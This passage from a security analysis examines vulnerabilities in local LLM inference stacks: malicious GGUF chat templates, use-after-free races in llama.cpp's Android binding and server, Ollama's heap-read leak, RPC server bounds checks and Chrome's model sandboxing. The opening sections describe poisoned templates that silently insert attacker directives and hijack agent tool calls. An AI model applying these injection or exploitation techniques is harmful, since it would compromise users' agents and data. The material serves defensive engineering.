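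Most of the news coverage repeats Düzgün's findings, but Cornelißen checked some of them independently. He queried Hugging Face's interface on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. He also found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. The hash in its listing matched the one Düzgün had published for a malicious file, which confirms that the file existed outside Düzgün's collection. Cornelißen didn't download the model or examine the template, so the account of what the templates and the trojan do still depends on Düzgün's analysis.

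The underlying method has better support than the claim about these five repositories, which relies on one researcher. Researchers at Pillar Security tested malicious templates on 18 models and four inference engines, according to the full title of their *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, and Düzgün notes that their tests included hijacking an agent's tool calls.

Five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000, which suggests that such attacks are rare on Hugging Face. But the scan could detect only patterns that Düzgün knew to look for, and it covered one site on one day.

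### Text that causes harm when someone acts on it

In both campaigns the model affected the scaffold only through its reply, so the returned-text assumption held. The approval example would have been safe because its proof allows for a reply containing the Mir2k command or a request to run the timdedid script. The reply could cause harm only if a person pasted the command into a terminal or an agent ran it with too little checking. ThreatRoundup therefore advises people not to run model-supplied commands they don't understand, and to keep agents with shell access away from machines that hold real accounts.

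In llama-cpp-python before version 0.2.72, by contrast, the template's code ran during the call, so even a careful check of the reply would have come too late. Both attacks start from the same metadata field in the same kind of file, but which assumption fails depends on what the rendering program lets the template access.

The November templates do break the companion premise, that a reply depends only on the prompt the scaffold sent. FIDES relies on that premise when it labels a reply. A template could add an attacker's directive to a conversation that contains only a trusted user's question. If the model then requests a command, FIDES would detect no untrusted input and could label the request as trustworthy. Costa and colleagues already treat the model as trusted, but with a GGUF file they would have to trust the template too.

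A scaffold can supply its own chat template instead of trusting the one in the model file. llama.cpp can load a template from a separate file, which ThreatRoundup recommends, and a developer can review that file once and reuse it. Templates are far easier to review than weights. Pillar's researchers point out that anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions, but few people treat templates as code that needs review. They count more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which only about 2,600 had distinct templates, so a reviewer would have far fewer templates to read than there are models.

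A team that had approved the Mir2k account's first upload and pinned its hash would have rejected the version with the malicious chat template, but pinning would not have revealed the trojan already in the approved file. Switching to safetensors would have removed the trojan's hiding place but would not have stopped the hidden instructions, because safetensors models keep their chat templates in a separate file that an attacker can alter in the same way.

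Hugging Face and LM Studio told Pillar in 2025 that they did not class poisoned templates as a vulnerability in their platforms, and left users to vet the models. That is a defensible description of the software, which renders templates as intended. Hugging Face still disabled the five repositories within days of Düzgün's report because, according to Faisal, they breached its content policy. But removing a repository from the site doesn't delete the copies on users' machines.

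## Object lifetimes: use-after-free in llama.cpp's Android binding and server

In the same audit that uncovered the cache-restore flaw, Tokarev and Itach also found memory errors in llama.cpp that don't require malformed data. These errors can occur with a valid model file and ordinary prompts. They happen when one part of the program releases an object that another part is still using, so they depend on timing.

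A process can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time and share the process's memory. An app with a chat window normally runs the model on a background thread, because the window would freeze if its own thread had to wait for the reply. Either thread can release the model's memory, and the operating system doesn't check whether the other is still using it.

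### Two threads and one context

llama.cpp's repository includes a sample Android app, with a binding that connects Kotlin, the main language for Android apps, to the engine's C++ functions. In builds b1886 to b7445, this binding contained CVE-2026-70640. The flaw concerns the context, the object that holds the engine's working memory for a conversation. A harmful sequence looks like this:

| Moment | Background thread | Window's thread |
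|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts generating a reply, using the context's address | Waits for the user |
| 2 | Computes the next token | The user leaves the chat |
| 3 | Is still computing | Releases the context |
| 4 | Uses the old address again | Stores something else, perhaps in the same memory |

At moment 4, the engine treats whatever is at the old address as its context. If nothing has reused the memory, the call may appear to work.

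Only one thread can hold a lock at a time. A lock prevents this kind of overlap only if every thread takes it before touching the shared data. According to Tokarev and Itach, some of the binding's functions took a lock, but it did not stop one thread from releasing the context while another was using it.

Kotlin's memory safety didn't help because its garbage collector, like the one in Node.js, manages only the language's own objects, and the context is a C++ object. *How ToolNeuron runs LLMs on Android*, a developer's account of another app, explains that Kotlin stores a native model's address as an ordinary integer. The collector doesn't treat this integer as an address, so the app has to decide when to release the model.

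Tokarev and Itach say in one place that Java or Kotlin code holds the sample's pointers, but in another that the pointers are global variables on the C++ side. The flaw would be the same either way, because neither arrangement records which threads are using the context.

The researchers report achieving code execution in an Android demonstration. They used the binding's benchmark function, which runs the model repeatedly and so leaves more time for a release to happen during a call. They consider ordinary text generation a plausible route too, but did not use it in the demonstration. Their recording shows them redirecting one of the engine's function calls. They describe two ways to get past address randomisation but do not state which they used.

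Android's restrictions stop the attacker's code from starting a shell, but it could read the app's private files and stored credentials.

VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Race Condition Use-After-Free via llama-android.cpp* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.3 out of 10. The score assumes a local, high-complexity attack that requires user action, although the description ends with "remote code execution". The record and the researchers' write-up also name different engine functions as the one that uses the freed memory. CISA listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 7 August.

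llama.cpp's developers replaced the binding on 17 December 2025, in build b7446. VulnCheck treats this as the fix, while Tokarev and Itach call the flaw partly patched. The new Kotlin code runs one call at a time, but the C++ functions underneath still share global pointers without a lock. Another native library in the same app could call them directly and cause the same overlap.

Apps that copied the old sample don't receive the new binding automatically. Tokarev and Itach report that dozens of projects copied the sample. They name several Android apps that run GGUF models but don't show which of these contain the flawed code.

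### The server's idle sleep

llama-server has had a similar problem since December 2025, when its developers added an option to unload an idle model. The option is `--sleep-idle-seconds`, and an attacker can trigger CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 remotely only if the operator has set it to a positive number. After that many seconds without a task, the server releases the model and its cache, and it reloads them when the next request arrives.

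In *server*, ngxson (2025), the maintainer who wrote the feature, chose to unload the model while keeping the server process alive. In one tester's run, this cut the server's main memory use from 43,836 MB to 442 MB and its graphics memory use from 31,811 MB to 733 MB.

ngxson ran into use-after-free errors while developing the feature. The chat-template code had used a pointer to released memory, and some request handlers had started work without first checking whether the server was asleep. The remedy was a rule for anyone who writes a new handler, which must begin by creating an object that waits until the model is available. ngxson had some doubts about the added complexity but judged it acceptable for the time being.

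This check protects only the start of a request. According to Tokarev and Itach, a handler confirms that the server is awake, releases the lock and then parses the request. If the main thread puts the server to sleep during parsing, it frees the model and its vocabulary. It clears some pointers to the freed objects, but not the one that handlers use to find the vocabulary, so the handler then tokenizes the text through a stale pointer.

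The server can count as idle at such a moment because ngxson's design measures idleness by incoming tasks, and a request that a handler is still parsing may not be a task yet. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) lists six kinds of request, including tokenizing and reranking text, that never enter the task queue. The flaw involving these requests has its own CVE number, CVE-2026-43632, but the same fix would cover both flaws.

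Tokarev and Itach did not demonstrate code execution on the server. AddressSanitizer confirmed that one thread used memory after another had released it. About once in 100 attempts, they also made the server read from an address that came from their own data, and they stopped there. They acknowledge that code execution would require more work, including a way past address randomisation. Choosing the address makes this more than an accidental crash, but they did not show that the read disclosed any data or that they could change anything in memory.

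VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) names remote code execution in its title and presents it as an established result in its description. The record for CVE-2026-43632 is worded more cautiously, as "a crash or potential code execution". Both flaws have a score of 9.2. In early August, CISA listed no exploitation of either.

A success rate of one in 100 would not protect a server that an attacker could attack repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. But failed attempts can crash the server, so the attacker may need something to restart it after each crash. Tokarev and Itach advise operators to investigate repeated crashes after idle periods.

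Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* calls the time window narrow and recommends turning the option off. It lists servers without idle sleep and programs that don't use the server as unaffected. An agent that loads llama.cpp directly therefore doesn't have this flaw, but its developers can make the same mistake in their own code for unloading models.

### Why the model call is not one step

The rule for a model call treats it as a single assignment, with one state before it and one state after. A real call can take many seconds, and the scaffold's other threads keep running. One of them may unload the model, cancel the reply or switch to another model. Here is the approval example with a second thread:

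```
Thread A                           Thread B

approved := false
reply := call(context, prompt)     free(context)
if approved then run(reply)
```

Thread B's code contains neither `approved` nor `reply`, so a reviewer looking for code that could set `approved` to true would skip it. But if `free` runs during the call, the engine may write its next results into the freed memory, which the memory manager could by then have reused for the approval record.

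The engine's own functions may contain no mistake in this case. They are correct as long as the context exists until they return, but the scaffold has broken that condition. A proof about the scaffold therefore has to cover both the thread that calls the engine and every thread that can release something the engine is using.

Checking that the context exists at the start of a call is not enough to prevent a use-after-free. Suppose a call makes this check and then uses the context three times. Thread B can safely release the context before the check, because the call can then refuse to continue, or after the last use. A release between the check and the first use, or in either gap between uses, is still unsafe. llama-server's sleep flaw falls between the check and the last use.

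Running native calls one at a time may also fail to prevent a use-after-free. In the old Android binding, generating a reply took one native call per token, so a queue could place the release between two tokens. The next call would then use a stale pointer unless the code checked again, so the protection has to last for the whole reply.

Tokarev and Itach found these flaws by reading the code in much the same way. They wrote out the steps for a single thread, divided them between two threads and looked for a release that could come before the last use. They then built tests for the dangerous orderings that seemed possible, because some orderings cannot occur in practice.

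### Keeping the model until every call has returned

The scaffold must not release a model or context until every call that uses it has returned. A lock can enforce this rule if the call holds it throughout:

```
call:     take the lock
          if the model is gone, reload it or return an error
          tokenize, compute and copy out the reply
          give up the lock

unload:   take the lock
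          free the model and clear every pointer to it
          give up the lock
```

An ordinary lock allows only one call at a time, so a program that serves several users can use a read-write lock instead. Many calls can hold it at once, but an unload has to hold it alone.

Another method is to count the model's users. The count starts at one, for the part of the program that loaded the model, and each call adds one when it begins and subtracts one when it returns. With two calls running, the count is three. A request to unload lowers it to two, and the model stays in memory until both calls have finished and the count reaches zero. Each call must check that the model still exists and raise the count in one indivisible step, because otherwise another thread could free the model between the two.

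The ToolNeuron app uses this kind of counter and frees the model when the last Kotlin reference goes away. This is safe as long as every running call holds a reference. micklab's *Technical Specification* describes a lock-based approach for another small project. A forced reload there can cancel the current reply, wait for the lock and then load the new configuration. Both accounts are developers' descriptions of their own designs, not test results.

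Cancelling a long reply before unloading keeps the unload from waiting for it to finish. The UI thread can leave any remaining wait to a background thread so that the app stays responsive. A scaffold that times out on a slow reply must likewise keep the context allocated until the engine has stopped.

Tokarev and Itach recommend a similar repair for llama-server, in which the server leaves no usable vocabulary pointer after unloading the model and a handler holds the sleep lock while it tokenizes. Clearing the pointer alone would not be enough, because a handler might already have copied it.

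Goose also needs this protection when the user switches models. Rust's ownership checks can help if the binding correctly represents the C++ object's lifetime.

The rule prevents an unload from invalidating the engine's memory during a call. Other threads can still change the scaffold's variables in the normal way, for example when a person approves an action, so the proof has to account for those changes separately.

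### The closed reports and the state of the fixes

Tokarev and Itach reported the flaws in the Android binding on 7 January 2026, after the maintainers had replaced it. The maintainers closed the reports the same day. The old binding was also in the `examples` folder of llama.cpp (2024), and the security policy that the maintainers adopted four days later does not list that folder as covered code.

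The handling of the server report is harder to explain, because the report concerned current code in a part of the project that the policy covers. Tokarev and Itach reported the flaw around April and state that the maintainers closed the report around May without a fix. The policy excludes bugs that only cause denial of service, and the project also tells users not to expose llama-server to untrusted networks. A maintainer who saw the flaw as only a crash might have rejected the report on either ground. This is a guess, since there is no known public reply from the maintainers to the researchers' account.

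The researchers asked VulnCheck for CVE numbers because, by their account, MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, never assigned any after they approached it in October 2025. They published their findings in August 2026, about four months after the server report and past the 90 days the policy requests. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* makes the same complaint in a post that also promotes the company's services. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, summarises the research but adds no independent test.

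Both server flaws were among the five still unpatched on 1 June 2026. VulnCheck's range of affected builds ends at b9060, but as with the cache-restore flaw, the end of the range doesn't mark a fix. In May, ggml-org's *server : free draft/MTP resources on sleep to fix VRAM leak* changed the function that unloads the model. The change was meant to stop a graphics memory leak, and its description doesn't mention the vocabulary pointer.

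Later records don't identify a fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) still had the status "new" in August and listed no fixed version. In September, Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* listed its package's status as undetermined. The developers may have removed the flaw in another change without anyone updating these entries, but an operator can't rely on that. Leaving `--sleep-idle-seconds` off avoids the problem. An operator who needs to free the memory can stop the whole server process, which also ends any request that might use a stale pointer.

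## Ollama and the llama.cpp RPC server: memory errors behind a process boundary

An agent that uses Ollama shares no memory with the inference engine. It sends the conversation to Ollama's server over HTTP, and the server passes it to another process that runs the model. A memory error in either of those processes can't change the agent's approval settings, but it can expose whatever the agent has sent. In May 2026 Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let outsiders read other people's conversations from the server's memory.

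### Ollama's server and runner

Ollama's installer sets up a background service, as *The life of an Ollama prompt* explains. By default, the service listens on port 11434 of localhost, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Even Ollama's own command-line chat sends HTTP requests to this port. In early 2024, the service called llama.cpp inside its own process through cgo, the Go language's mechanism for calling C code.

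The developers later moved the model into a child process called the runner. pkg.go.dev's *llm* (2025), the reference page for one of Ollama's Go packages, lists a function that starts the runner and returns its port number. A diagram by SonarSource (2025), a code-security company, shows the same structure:

```
agent           sends the conversation, receives the reply
    |           HTTP, port 11434
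ollama serve    manages model files, passes requests on
    |           another local port
runner          loads the weights and computes the reply
```

The package also lets the server check whether the runner has exited and collect its error messages. If llama.cpp crashes, the server can therefore report a failed request, and the agent keeps its conversation and approvals.

By version 0.30.8, released in June 2026, the runner could be llama.cpp's own llama-server, which Ollama (2026) says it wraps "as a subprocess". Ollama therefore depends on llama-server's code, which has had other memory errors besides the use-after-free flaws in its idle sleep. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write that a request could cause by giving a negative number where the server expected a positive one. The entry dates from January, before Ollama 0.30. Because the runner is a separate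 process, such a write would damage its memory but not the Ollama server's or the agent's.

Ollama's developers promote it for use with agents, and their *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) gives one-line commands that start Claude Code, Hermes Agent or OpenClaw with a local model. These agents send their conversations, including tool results, to the Ollama server.

### CVE-2026-7482: a tensor larger than its data

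When a user imports a model, Ollama can quantize it, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, for example in two bytes each instead of four. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) places the flaw in this conversion. The code is in Ollama's server package, so the separate runner process offered no protection.

The conversion multiplied a tensor's declared dimensions to get the number of elements, then read that many from memory without checking that the file contained enough data. If a file declares a tensor of 10 by 100 two-byte numbers but supplies only 200 bytes, the conversion reads 2,000 bytes, and the last 1,800 come from whatever lies after the buffer on the heap. Unlike most of llama.cpp's parser flaws, this one did not involve an integer overflow.

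The server then saved the converted numbers, including the stray memory, as a new model. An attacker could collect the file by having Ollama upload it to a registry. Neither importing nor uploading required a login.

Ollama 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. According to Cyera's advisory, *Bleeding Llama*, the patch compares the element count with the buffer's real size before the conversion.

### How Go allowed the read

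Go is a memory-safe language. It normally represents a stretch of memory as a slice, which combines a pointer with a length, and stops the program if an index falls outside that length. However, Go's `unsafe` package lets programmers build a slice from any pointer and any length. Go then checks indexes against that length, even if the real buffer is shorter.

The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, identifies `unsafe.Slice` as part of the cause in its note *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026). The length passed to `unsafe.Slice` came from the uploaded file. Cyera's research post, also titled *Bleeding Llama*, adds that for some number types the loop ran in a ggml function, which received a pointer and a count and could not check either.

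Programs that handle tensors often need such shortcuts, because the data arrives as plain bytes and native libraries take pointers. Reviewers of Go code can at least search the source for the word `unsafe`, whereas C++ has no comparable marker. Cyera claims that Ollama used the `unsafe` package in just one place, where the flaw was.

The CERT note concerns a separately numbered flaw, CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown found with the help of AI. Its description matches Cyera's so closely that the two are probably the same bug. The centre notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera's report, and got no reply. In its note of 22 April, the centre said no patch was available, although Ollama had shown Cyera a proposed fix on 25 February. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, which is little help to operators trying to tell whether 0.17.1 fixes the flaw.

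According to the note, an attacker could also write to heap memory and perhaps take over the whole system, but its technical details support only the read. The only write it describes is the server saving the leaked bytes in a new model, which is not memory corruption. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, which fits the published evidence better.

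### What the server had in memory

Cyera tested the flaw on a server with three users chatting with the same model. The researchers recovered users' prompts, system prompts from other models, and the machine's environment variables. They demonstrated disclosure, the second of the four degrees of breach, but did not claim control of execution.

The test used ordinary chats, but Cyera warns that agents such as Claude Code would expose more data because all their tool outputs go to the server too. An agent resends the conversation at every turn. If it reads a configuration file containing a database password and the task takes five more turns, it will probably send the password five times. Programs don't normally erase memory when they release it, so old copies can remain on the heap after the conversation ends.

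The server's environment variables are a separate problem, since the agent never sends them. On many machines they include API keys. A program that starts another program normally passes on a copy of its own variables, so an agent that launches a model server should first remove its keys from that copy. Otherwise the engine will have the keys even though it runs in a separate process.

Cyera estimated that 300,000 servers were exposed, but neither its advisory nor its research post explains how they were counted. The figure covers servers that the researchers considered reachable from the internet. It doesn't measure how many ran a vulnerable version or how many an attacker read from, but The Hacker News reported that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers".

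Sources also disagree about why so many servers are reachable. Cyera states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. OSV and Red Hat list localhost as the default, and OSV attributes the exposure to a documented and widely used setting that opens the server to other machines. The second account seems right because it also matches the older description of Ollama's installer. A person who installs Ollama on a laptop and keeps the default settings is therefore not exposed to the internet.

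An agent that runs commands can reach the server even if the server listens only on localhost. Prompt injection could in principle make the agent send an attacker's requests, although none of the reports describes such an attack.

Cyera advises operators of exposed servers to install the fix, put a login in front of the server and replace any keys that were in its memory. Many operators had little reason to hurry before May. Cyera had warned Ollama in February that users would not see the urgency of a fix not labelled as a security patch. Its request to MITRE for a CVE number also went unresolved for almost two months, and Echo, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, eventually issued one.

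### Integrity and confidentiality

*Integrity* means nobody has changed data improperly, and *confidentiality* means nobody has read it improperly. Running the engine in a separate process protects the integrity of the agent's memory against errors in the engine. It protects confidentiality only for data that the agent does not send to the engine.

The rule for a model call shows the first half. Let s stand for the entire contents of the server's memory, and allow the call to change all of it:

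```
{ ∀v. ∀s. Q[v/reply, s/server] }   reply := call(prompt)   { Q }
```

The proof from the approval example still works even if a memory error has overwritten every byte in Ollama's process, because the fact `approved = false` does not involve `reply` or `server`.

No similar argument applies to secrets. Once the agent has sent a message, the server has a copy, and the agent's code cannot control who reads it. FIDES can stop a secret from reaching a public tool because that flow passes through the planner, but CVE-2026-7482 leaked data through a model file that the planner never handled.

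| Data | Memory error in an in-process engine | Memory error in an Ollama server |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and permission settings | Could read or change them | Cannot reach them |
| The conversation | Could read or change the agent's own copy | Could read or change the server's copy |
| Keys the agent never sends | Could read them | Could read them only if the server also has them |
| Other users' conversations | Could read those in the same agent | Could read those on the same server |

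The last row can favour the in-process design. When one person runs Goose alone, the process holds only that person's data, whereas a shared company server collects everyone's. Giving each team its own server would reduce what one leak can disclose, but the model would have to be loaded several times. Agents can also remove passwords and keys from tool results before sending the results to the server, which helps with hosted models as well.

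A stray write that alters the server's copy of the conversation can affect the agent's next step, because the model may respond to text that nobody sent. The returned-text assumption already covers such a reply.

### When an attacker controls the server

The proof about approvals assumes that the server can influence the agent only by replying. That assumption holds for a stray write within the server's process, but it may not hold if an attacker can run code there. Operating systems often let a program debug other programs under the same user account, and a debugger can write to their memory. The attacker's code could also edit the agent's settings on disk. Preventing both attacks requires operating-system restrictions on the server, or at least a separate account for it.

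Gerste reports in *Ollama Remote Code Execution* that Ollama versions before 0.7.0 had an out-of-bounds write in the code that parses model files, and that an attacker could use it to run commands on the host.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-37032, let an attacker overwrite files elsewhere on the machine without a memory error, because Ollama failed to check a file path while downloading a model (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In container setups where the server ran with full administrator rights, this led to code execution. Such an attack would have left the agent's memory untouched but might have changed its program files or saved permissions. The rule for program variables doesn't protect facts about files, so the file system has to protect them.

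### The RPC server's protocol

llama.cpp has another process boundary, this one inside the engine. RPC stands for remote procedure call, in which one program asks another to run a function. The RPC server in ggml lets llama.cpp spread a model's calculations over several processors or machines. The client describes tensors, sends their data and asks the server to carry out operations on them.

This protocol gives the client far more influence over memory than Ollama's HTTP interface does. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, found that the server identified buffers to clients by their actual memory addresses and treated those addresses as pointers again when clients sent them back. The server checked buffer addresses against a list of known buffers, at least in the code Rohlf quotes, but revealing them still helps an attacker defeat address randomisation. Tensor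 descriptions contained further addresses.

If the server uses addresses that the client supplies, it reads and writes its own memory on the client's behalf. The process boundary then protects the server only if the server checks every such address.

ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (26 November 2026) reproduces the record of a flaw in one of these checks. When copying one tensor to another, the server could accept a destination that began before the start of the buffer. According to the record, this happened when the destination tensor had no elements. An attacker could then write elsewhere on the server's heap without logging in. The flaw affected builds from b11450 until b12658, which fixed it.

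A correct check has to cover both ends of the buffer. For a buffer that starts at address b and holds s bytes, a copy of n bytes to address a is safe if:

```
a ≥ b    and    n ≤ s    and    a − b ≤ s − n
```

A 100-byte buffer that starts at address 1,000 ends at 1,100. A 20-byte copy to address 960 would end at 980, so a check on the end alone would allow it. The condition a ≥ b rejects it because 960 is less than 1,000. The last condition uses subtraction because adding a and n could produce a sum that wraps around.

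The record lists a crash or code execution as possible results but describes no demonstration of either. ThreatRoundup lists no public exploit and no known attacks. The score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects what the flaw might allow. Code execution is still plausible, since Ruikai Peng exploited a different heap overflow in the same server in earlier work that Rohlf cites.

Several other records describe similar failures:

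| Flaw | What the server did wrong | Fixed in build |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42478 | Read from an address that the client chose | b3561 |
| CVE-2026-34159 | Skipped every bounds check if a tensor named no buffer | b8492 |
| CVE-2026-39909 | Repeated a stored calculation after releasing its buffers | b8585 |
| CVE-2026-137567 | Accepted a destination before the start of a buffer | b12658 |

OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024) reports only a read, with a moderate severity score of 5.3. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes reads and writes anywhere in the process, leading to remote code execution. Averlon's *CVE-2026-39909* reports the same for the use-after-free. The April and November flaws both involved buffer addresses that the server disclosed to clients, the weakness Rohlf had described in July 2025. He had proposed replacing buffer pointers with random numbers that the server looks up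 in a table, but warned that many other address leaks remained.

The maintainers have documented that the server is insecure. When Rohlf wrote, they had stopped issuing advisories for it until they had more confidence in the code. He agrees with them that nobody should expose it on a public interface. That seems fair for an optional component, but it leaves some reports unanswered. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a remaining deserialization flaw and notes that GitHub automatically closed the report for inactivity. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes the same outcome for a report of a failed assertion that a remote client can trigger.

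Most agents never use the RPC server. When one does, the server runs as a separate process, so its memory errors can't directly damage the agent's memory, although corrupted calculations could change the reply. The danger is greater for the machine that runs the server, because an attacker who took control of the server could act with the permissions of its account. Operators can reduce this risk by allowing connections only from the client machine.

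### Attacks from the server on its client

In all of these cases a client attacks a server. An attack by a server on its client would matter more for the returned-text assumption, because the agent is the client. A hostile server can send a false reply, which the assumption allows, or a malformed response that exploits an error in the client code that reads it.

With an HTTP interface, that code is mainly an HTTP library and a JSON parser. The proof about approvals still depends on this code having no memory errors, but it is much smaller than an inference engine, and agents written in Rust or JavaScript can use parsers written in memory-safe languages. An agent that embeds llama.cpp as an RPC client is less protected, because C++ code in the agent's own process reads what the remote server sends.

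A documented case in Ollama's Windows client is similar, though it involves an update server rather than one that runs a model. The Hacker News reports that Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security firm Striga found two flaws in the client's updater. The updater didn't verify the signature on a downloaded update (CVE-2026-42248), and it built a file path from unchecked data in the server's response (CVE-2026-42249). An attacker who controlled the response could place a program where Windows would run it at every login.

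Neither flaw is a memory error. To exploit them, an attacker must first redirect the client's update requests or control the server that answers them. The program would run with the user's rights, so it could open the files of any agent under the same account. The flaws were still unpatched when the article appeared in May. CERT Polska, which coordinated the disclosure, listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable, and Dmitruk extended the range to 0.22.0. Users were advised to turn off automatic updates and remove Ollama from the Windows Startup folder until a fix arrived.

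## Chrome and Firefox: running models in a restricted process

Ollama runs outside the agent's process, but an attacker who takes control of it can still open any file that the account it runs under can read. Chrome and Firefox run language models on text from web pages, so their developers have had to plan for an attacker taking control of the engine. Both browsers run the model in a separate process and use a sandbox to remove most of that process's rights, and an agent's developers could do the same.

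### The rule of 2

Google builds Chrome on an open-source project called Chromium. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* is a guideline for code that handles data from the internet. Such code may combine at most two of these properties:

- untrustworthy input
- a language without memory safety, such as C or C++
- high privilege

The rule in *Chromium Docs* dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025). C++ code may run with high privilege if Chrome can verify where its input came from. It may read an untrusted file if it runs in a sandbox, where an attacker gains little from a successful attack. Code in a memory-safe language may read the same file with high privilege, because memory errors are much less likely. When memory-unsafe code reads untrusted input with high privilege, a bug usually leads to a vulnerability of High or Critical severity. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public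 Critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

Chromium's developers count any process that runs under a person's account as highly privileged, not only one with administrator rights, because it can do whatever that person can do. Goose with its built-in engine therefore has all three properties, and so does a llama-server that OpenClaw starts under the user's account. Running llama-server in a separate process protects OpenClaw's memory, but the engine still has more privilege than the rule allows.

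Goose's Rust code doesn't satisfy the rule either. Chromium's developers don't count Android's Java interfaces as memory-safe when they only pass calls on to C++ code. A Rust binding to llama.cpp works the same way.

Chromium still contains code that breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, its network process is written in C++, handles untrusted data and has no sandbox by default. Its developers focus first on avoiding new violations and remove old ones over time. They have replaced a C++ parser for JSON, a common text format for structured data, with one in Rust.

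### Guidelines for large models

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the rule to inference engines. Developers must treat an engine like any other memory-unsafe code and sandbox it if it processes complex untrusted data, such as images, audio or video. They can instead decode an image in a separate sandboxed process and send the engine only the pixels. Either arrangement would have limited the damage from the video-decoder flaw in vLLM.

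Data should pass between processes as typed messages. The type fixes in advance which fields a message has and what each may contain, for example one string and one number. Reading such a message is much simpler than reading a GGUF file or a JPEG 2000 image, so the decoder can be small and developers can fuzz it heavily. A sandboxed process should also use typed messages to send results back to a privileged one.

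Under the guidelines, Chrome's developers must assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. This is the same assumption as "for every string v" in the rule for a model call. The developers must either parse the output in a sandbox or restrict it to simple types, such as a list of numbers. An agent's tool requests are structured text, so they would need a sandboxed parser or a very simple format. vLLM parsed Qwen3-Coder's tool requests with neither protection, and its parser ran part of the model's reply as code.

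The guidelines also recommend limiting output size, checking input size and format, and turning off custom operations that might parse complicated formats.

### The exception for plain text

Chromium's developers require complex processing to be sandboxed, but they don't consider it complex when a model only tokenizes a string and then performs inference. Most calls to a text-only language model would therefore be exempt.

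CVE-2025-52566, a flaw in llama.cpp's tokenizer, is evidence against this exception because it let text alone overflow a heap buffer. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the rule of 2, according to which the risk of exploitable bugs rises whenever code branches on the bytes it processes. A tokenizer branches this way constantly as it compares the text with its vocabulary to decide where each token ends.

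The exception has some merit. Triggering the llama.cpp flaw probably required gigabytes of text, and the size check that the guidelines recommend would have stopped it. A tokenizer is also much smaller than a video decoder, so developers can test it more thoroughly. These are reasons to expect fewer memory errors, but an agent that can run commands still needs protection from the ones that remain. Google doesn't rely on the exception for Chrome's own language model, which has a dedicated sandbox type even though it mostly handles text.

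### Models from a verified source

Chromium's guidelines also let developers assume that a model is as safe as other Chrome code if Chrome can verify its origin. Chrome's Component Updater, which delivers parts of the browser, can do this by proving cryptographically that a file came from Google. Developers must still choose where to run the model based on what it does and what data it reads.

A flaw in SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, is a useful test of this trust. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026), versions before 0.2.1 could access invalid memory when loading a model file that normal training would not produce. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260* lists a crash, information disclosure and potentially code execution as possible effects, but describes no demonstration. Chrome may use SentencePiece, since its interface for loading models has a field named `sp_model`. But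 if Google delivers only normally trained files, an outsider cannot supply a crafted one for Chrome's own model.

An attacker who compromised Google's delivery system could send a malicious model, but could probably also replace parts of Chrome, so trusting the same system for models adds little risk. Verifying a model, however, can't establish that the engine will handle every prompt correctly.

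Verification also doesn't help when a website supplies the model. WebNN, an experimental web interface, lets a page describe a neural network's calculations for the browser to run. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 147 Patches 60 Vulnerabilities, Including Two Critical Flaws Worth $86,000* reports a heap overflow and an integer overflow in WebML, the Chrome component that runs machine-learning models. Google fixed both in April 2026. A month earlier, it fixed three other WebML overflows, one of them rated Critical, according to FreeBSD's copy of the release notes. Rapid7's *Google Chrome Vulnerability* (2026) says April's heap overflow, CVE-2026-5858, lets an attacker execute code through a crafted page, but includes no demonstration.

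Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11147* (2026) describes a later WebML flaw, a use-after-free on Windows that allowed code execution "inside a sandbox". Chromium's developers rated it Medium, whereas they had rated CVE-2026-5858 Critical. The records don't explain the difference, but the sandbox is the likely reason, because Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* reserves Critical for flaws that give an attacker the user's full privileges.

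Goose users typically download a model from a stranger on Hugging Face, so their situation is more like a browser running a website's model than Chrome running Google's own model.

### Chrome's model process

Chrome can download Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, and let websites use it for tasks such as summarising text. *Looking Inside Chromium’s On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by an engineer at Island, which makes a Chromium-based browser, describes how the model runs. It has its own process, which appears in the browser's task manager as the On-Device Model Service. The engineer saw this process crash many times, and each time the browser could recover by starting a new one. The process runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits access to files. Google doesn't publish the code for the engine that runs the model, so outsiders can examine the sandbox's restrictions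 more easily than they can examine the engine.

Chromium (2023) defines the messages for loading a model and allows only the main browser process to send them. The browser opens the model's files and passes the open files to the model process, which therefore doesn't need permission to find them on disk. In the cited revision, most of the files are read-only, but the weights file is not, and a comment in the code marks this as something to fix. The browser also limits the combined number of input and output tokens.

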